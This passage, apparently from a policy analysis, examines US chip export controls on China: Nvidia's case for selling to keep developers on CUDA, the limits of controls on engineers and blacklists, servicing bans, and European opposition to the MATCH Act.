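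The comparison between types of machine is probably the most informative, since the same government supports Chinese makers of all of them. But foreign governments restrict the machines that are hardest to build, so slow progress on those would not by itself show that Chinese makers learn nothing from being denied them. Huawei's output is already some evidence for Allen's side, because memory seems to limit it more than demand does.

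### Selling chips to keep customers on CUDA

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, made a different case for selling. In April he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The argument is that Chinese programmers who can buy Nvidia's chips will keep writing for CUDA, and that Huawei's software will stay poor because few people use it. AMD's experience supports the premise that software improves with use, since its software had the most bugs where Meta did not use it.

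There is some evidence that selling Nvidia chips to China kept its developers dependent on them, since DeepSeek's long habit of designing for Nvidia's GPUs may have contributed to its failed run on Huawei's Ascend chips. But the H800s that kept DeepSeek on CUDA also trained DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model.

Dependence on CUDA has probably weakened since then. DeepSeek has published Ascend versions of its main kernels, and AI agents can now port software in days. Beijing also restricts imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that China approves them case by case and that most of each company's allowance must stay outside the mainland. Huang could not keep Chinese programmers on the product while their government was rationing it.

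The policy also undermines itself, because dependence is useful to Washington only if Washington might cut off the supply, and buyers know this. BIS restricted the H20 in spring 2025, approved it that August and opened the way for the H200 the next January, before Nvidia stopped shipping it in November. A Chinese laboratory that watched this would be foolish not to prepare for Ascend, even if it preferred Nvidia. Large, reliable sales over several years could slow the move to Huawei's software somewhat, but American politics has not allowed them.

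### Guarding people instead of goods

Controls on people reach knowledge that controls on goods miss, because engineers take their experience with them when they move. But these controls have to take effect before the engineers teach others, and they work only on people over whom a government has legal authority. Much of the world's experience in lithography, contract manufacturing and HBM belongs to Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean engineers. Taiwan and South Korea have prosecuted some of them, mostly for taking documents.

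Blacklists of companies have a similar weakness, because engineers can move to a company that isn't listed. When Huawei sold its phone brand Honor in November 2020, it reportedly transferred some of its research teams and design technology as well. BIS did not blacklist Honor, so Honor could license foreign technology and work with foreign partners again, according to the Congressional Research Service.

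Rules that restrict people can also drive away the people they are meant to keep. An American who has built a career at a Chinese chipmaker has to choose between the job and US citizenship. AMEC, one of China's leading chip equipment makers, listed its founder Gerald Yin as American for years, then as Chinese in its 2024 annual report. If the United States applied deemed-export rules broadly, it would put similar pressure on Chinese engineers at American companies, and those who went home would take more experience with them than any visiting student could. Keeping students out would not reliably solve the problem either. CSIS found that DeepSeek's technical team had apparently trained almost entirely in China.

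Controls on servicing avoid several of these problems. They apply to a few companies that governments can inspect, they affect machines already in place, and they do not force anyone to change employer or nationality. A factory's own staff also learn by watching ASML's engineers find faults, so when the engineers are withdrawn, the factory loses this training as well as the repairs. But its staff then have to practise alone, as Iran's centrifuge engineers did, and would probably become good at repairs that need skill but no new parts. A servicing ban is therefore likely to limit the spread of tacit knowledge more than a ban on individual advisers in its first years, and less later.

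The main difficulty with the MATCH Act is securing allied consent, because the most important machines are Dutch. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of sales is at risk. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that the proposed controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent. ASML, which has an obvious commercial interest, says a blockade would only speed up China's own equipment makers.

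Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden have backed the Dutch government's opposition. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, quotes the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Xinhua has reason to emphasize a dispute among China's rivals, but Dutch ministers have been as blunt in their own parliament.

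Washington could probably force a servicing ban on ASML, since the company makes the lasers for its DUV machines in San Diego. But the ban would depend on Dutch officials checking where parts and engineers go and on ASML reporting odd requests from customers, and both may take less care if they are coerced. European suppliers would also have a reason to replace the American parts in their machines, and each replacement would leave the United States with less to withhold the next time.
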